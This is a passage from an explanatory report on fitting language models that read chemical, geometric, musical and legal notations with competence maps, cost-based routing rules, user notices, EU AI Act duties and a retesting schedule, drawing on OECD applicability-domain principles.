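Regulators have long required something similar of programs that predict a chemical's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five kinds of information that should come with such a model. One is a defined domain of applicability, because these models simplify chemistry and can predict reliably only for some kinds of structure.

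The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) describes the domain as the range of structures and predicted values within which a model reaches a given reliability. An assessor checks each prediction separately, because even a valid model can make unacceptable ones. The assessor should normally disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside the domain. For a substance near the boundary, the decision depends on other evidence, such as how well the model did on similar substances.

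*Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemistry, includes 11 ways to draw the boundary. One of the simplest is a bounding box. If all the training molecules have 3 to 40 atoms and 0 to 4 rings, a molecule with 60 atoms is outside the box. But the box can include regions with no training molecules. A chain of 40 atoms with no rings would count as inside even if every large training molecule had at least three rings. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this by measuring the distance to the most similar training molecules.

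The boundary also needs a cut-off. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) estimates how densely the training data covers the area around a new material, and places the boundary where the model's errors become worse than those of a naive model, such as one that always predicts the average.

Even a good boundary is reliable only on average. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) points out that a prediction close to the training data can have a larger error than one far from it.

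Distance from the training data is the part that transfers worst to a general language model, because the training data is enormous and often secret. Familiar text can also be hard to read, as the chain of 40 carbons in the section on warning signs shows. And a toxicity model predicts one property, whereas a language model might count the atoms in a string correctly but get the rings wrong.

A deployer can instead measure how far an input is from the test items. If the tests covered molecules with 3 to 20 atoms and up to two rings, a string for a molecule with 18 atoms and five rings is outside the tested range, even though its atom count is within it. None of these papers tests whether such a boundary predicts when a language model will misread an input, so it is best treated as a way to detect untested inputs.

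Several of the OECD's other recommendations apply with little change:

- **Narrow the domain to raise accuracy.** Across both tested lengths in the invented map, the model reads 450 of 500 ordinary SMILES strings correctly, or 90%. Limited to 20 atoms, it reads all of them correctly.
- **Assess each purpose separately.** A map good enough for sorting a database may not be good enough for a safety report.
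- **Don't take "nothing found" as proof of safety.** A toxicity model may predict no effect because it has never learned about a harmful fragment. In the same way, a language model may report no problem with a citation because it couldn't check it.
- **Keep test items out of development.** If the deployer used the test items to improve the prompt, the map will overestimate accuracy on new inputs.

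### Letting the costs set the bar

The accuracy a cell needs depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of the alternative. Suppose a wrong answer costs $20, and a human check costs $2 and always finds the right answer. If the model's accuracy is *a*, its unchecked answers cost an average of $20(1 − *a*) each, which is cheaper than checking only if *a* is above 90%.

The lower a tool's cost, the more accurate the model must be to justify answering without it. If a parser costs 0.3 per use and gives the right answer 99% of the time, and a wrong answer costs 20, the parser's average cost is 0.3 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.5. The unaided answer's average cost, 20(1 − *a*), is lower only if the model's accuracy *a* is above 97.5%.

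In general, the unaided answer is cheaper if

*a* > *r* − *c*/*L*

where *r* is the reliability of the alternative, *c* its cost and *L* the cost of a wrong answer. People make mistakes too. If the human check were right only 95% of the time, the bar would fall from 90% to 85%.

The deployer can compare each bar with the lower end of the interval in the map:

| Input | Best alternative | Bar | Lower end of interval | Rule |
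|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES, up to 20 atoms | Parser | 97.5% | 98.7% | Answer unaided |
| SMILES, 21 to 40 atoms, or with charges or isotopes | Parser | 97.5% | Unknown | Use the parser |
| SMILES, over 40 atoms | Parser | 97.5% | 69% | Use the parser |
| WKT, up to 20 corners | Parser | 97.5% | 96.4% | Use the parser |
| Score, clean image | Human | 90% | 91.5% | Answer unaided |
| Score, old scan | Human | 90% | 47% | Ask for a digital file, or send to a human |

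The model reads polygons more accurately than clean score images, but it is allowed to answer unaided only for the scores. This is because a parser can handle the polygons instead, and it costs much less than the person who would otherwise have to read the scores.

Using the lower end of the interval is deliberately cautious. The model's observed accuracy of 99% would clear the bar for polygons too. The model would need to answer about 150 questions without an error for the lower end to clear a bar of 97.5%.

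The rule for short SMILES strings assumes an extra penalty of 0.3 for using the parser. If the parser already runs as an input check and can count the carbons with no extra penalty, the required accuracy rises to 99%, and 300 correct answers are no longer enough. It then makes sense to use the parser for every question it can answer and leave the model the questions that also need chemical knowledge. For these questions, the deployer should compare accuracy on the whole task with and without the parser, because the parser removes only the misreadings.

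A warning signal changes the calculation because the deployer can pay for help only when the signal appears. The section on warning signs had an example in which a model misread 50 of 1,000 inputs, and a signal caught 30 of them with 38 false alarms. The table gives the total cost of five policies for that case and for a model that misreads only 10:

| Policy | 50 misread | 10 misread |
|---|---|---|
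| Answer everything unaided | 1,000 | 200 |
| Send inputs with a warning to a human | 536 | 172 |
| Send inputs with a warning to the tool | 434 | 103 |
| Send everything to the tool | 500 | 500 |
| Send everything to a human | 2,000 | 2,000 |

With 50 misreadings, the cheapest policy is to use the tool only after a warning, but this depends on a better signal than the ones researchers have measured. A signal like the one for damaged prose would catch only about 13 of the 50. The policy would then cost about 765, which is more than using the tool for everything.

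### Routing each input

The rules can then run as a short program in front of the model:

1. Identify the format. If the program can't tell which one it is, ask the user.
2. Run the parser. If the input is broken, report the fault and stop.
3. Look for missing conventions, such as the coordinate order. If the answer depends on one, ask.
4. Find the input's row in the map and follow its rule. Treat an unknown row as one that fails the bar.

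When the rule is to get help from software, the program can convert the input or call a tool. Conversion suits questions that still need the model's reasoning, because it gives the model the same content in a notation it reads better. For questions such as how large an area is or how many atoms a molecule has, a tool is suitable because it computes the answer directly.

*Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' performance depended less on a molecule's size and ring structure with MolJSON, a JSON-based notation for molecules, than with SMILES or systematic names. For molecules without rings, the errors that grew with size seemed to arise mainly when models wrote SMILES or names rather than read them. The deployer may therefore need to convert output as well as input, by having the model write MolJSON and a program turn it into SMILES.

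Calling a tool makes the most sense when good software already exists. Hu and colleagues report nearly perfect scores for chemists, search engines and professional drawing software on their questions about writing down chemical structures, and much lower scores for language models.

Conversion can lose information. For example, a list of atoms and bonds that leaves out handedness is the same for both mirror-image forms of alanine. The program can catch this by converting the result back and comparing its canonical form with the original's. It should also send the tool the user's original string rather than a copy retyped by the model, which may contain changes.

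An input that goes to a person should come with the original text, the parser's report and the model's reading, so the person can compare them without starting from scratch.

### What to tell users

Users need to know the limits before they rely on an answer. A notice next to the input box could say:

*"Reads SMILES for single molecules of up to 20 atoms. Software handles longer strings. Checks that a legal citation is well formed, but not that the case exists. Last tested on 1 December 2026."*

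The answer should state which route the program used and any convention it assumed, such as longitude first. If the program converted the input, the user should be able to see the converted version.

EU law will require some of this information for certain systems. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current text of the rule on instructions for use, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. The provider, usually the company that builds the system, has to include:

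- the system's intended purpose;
- its tested accuracy, the metrics behind that figure, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
- specifications for the input data, when appropriate;
- any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at the time of the initial assessment;
- the maintenance it needs and how often, including software updates.

A competence map would supply much of the information that Article 13 requires. Its columns give the accuracy and the metrics used, the input size is a circumstance that affects accuracy, and the scope statement specifies the input data. But Article 13 doesn't mention notations, misses or false alarms, so a provider could probably comply by reporting a single accuracy figure if no more specific limits were foreseeable.

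Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties will start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for those connected with products under certain EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Many tools that read molecules or music will never count as high-risk.

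Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, the provider of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it the format and maximum size of the model's inputs and outputs. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to keeping the documentation up to date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

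But the annex's examples of input types are "text" and "image". SMILES, WKT, ABC and citations are all text, so a provider can meet the requirement without saying which of them the model can read. The maximum size is how much text a model can take in, which may be far more than it can read accurately. Deployers therefore still have to run their own tests.

According to the European Commission, a separate rule that has applied since 2 August 2026 requires providers to design their systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. They may still not know whether the system can read what they have pasted.

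### How a correct map can still mislead

An average success rate can hide important differences between requests. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Llama-3.1-70B followed every instruction in 20% of 2,180 requests for a tune, but the rate was 63% for requests with one instruction and 4% for those with four. A deployer who knew only the average would underestimate the model on simple requests and overestimate it on complicated ones. Musical scores that parsed also often failed to follow the instructions. On a mixed set of requests, 97% of the model's scores parsed, but only 38% followed every instruction.

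Length may not be the right way to divide the inputs. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* found that errors also varied with the number of rings and how they were joined, so two SMILES strings of the same length can belong in different rows. If errors within a row cluster around some feature, the deployer should split the row by that feature and test each part on new items.

The test inputs may also be easier than the ones users send. In the invented map, 60% of the tested SMILES strings were short, which gave the average of 90%. If only 30% of users' strings are short and the other 70% have over 40 atoms, the expected accuracy is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5%. Repeating the calculation with the ends of the two intervals gives a rough range of 78% to 86%.

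Unknown rows widen that range. If a tenth of all strings fall into them, accuracy on that tenth could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the range becomes 70% to 88%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this calculation more carefully, weighting each type of task by how often users need it and giving lower and upper bounds on reliability. The weights have to come from real traffic, so the deployer should log the format, length and route of each input.

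### When to test again

A new model version can make the whole map out of date. Opus 5.5 rejected the impossible beams that Opus 5 had mostly accepted, but GPT-5.1 gave false citations more often than the best GPT-4o release. The OECD tells assessors who have a different version of a chemistry model to investigate any differences in its outputs. Deployers should use a fixed version of a language model where the provider offers one, and rerun the tests before switching to another.

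A new prompt can matter as much. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested models on some questions they should answer and some they should decline. Llama-3-8B's combined score ranged from 28% to 44% depending only on the prompt's wording. The highest-scoring wording got the model to decline 73% of the questions it should have declined, but lowered its accuracy on the others from 41% to 37%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the same wording made almost no difference compared with the standard prompt. A prompt that improves one model's map therefore needs testing again on the next model.

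The deployer should also retest after changing the parser, the tools or the answer form, and when the logs show many inputs from an unknown row.

Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it, so a small regular test is also useful. Suppose a row has an accuracy of 98%, and the deployer runs 50 new probes from it every week and sets an alarm to go off at five or more errors. If nothing has changed, the alarm goes off by chance in about 3 weeks out of 1,000. If accuracy falls to 85%, it goes off in the first week about 89% of the time. If accuracy falls only to 95%, which is below the 97.5% bar, it has about a 10% chance of going off in any one week. To catch a drop of that size sooner, the deployer has to add up the errors over several weeks or rerun the full test.
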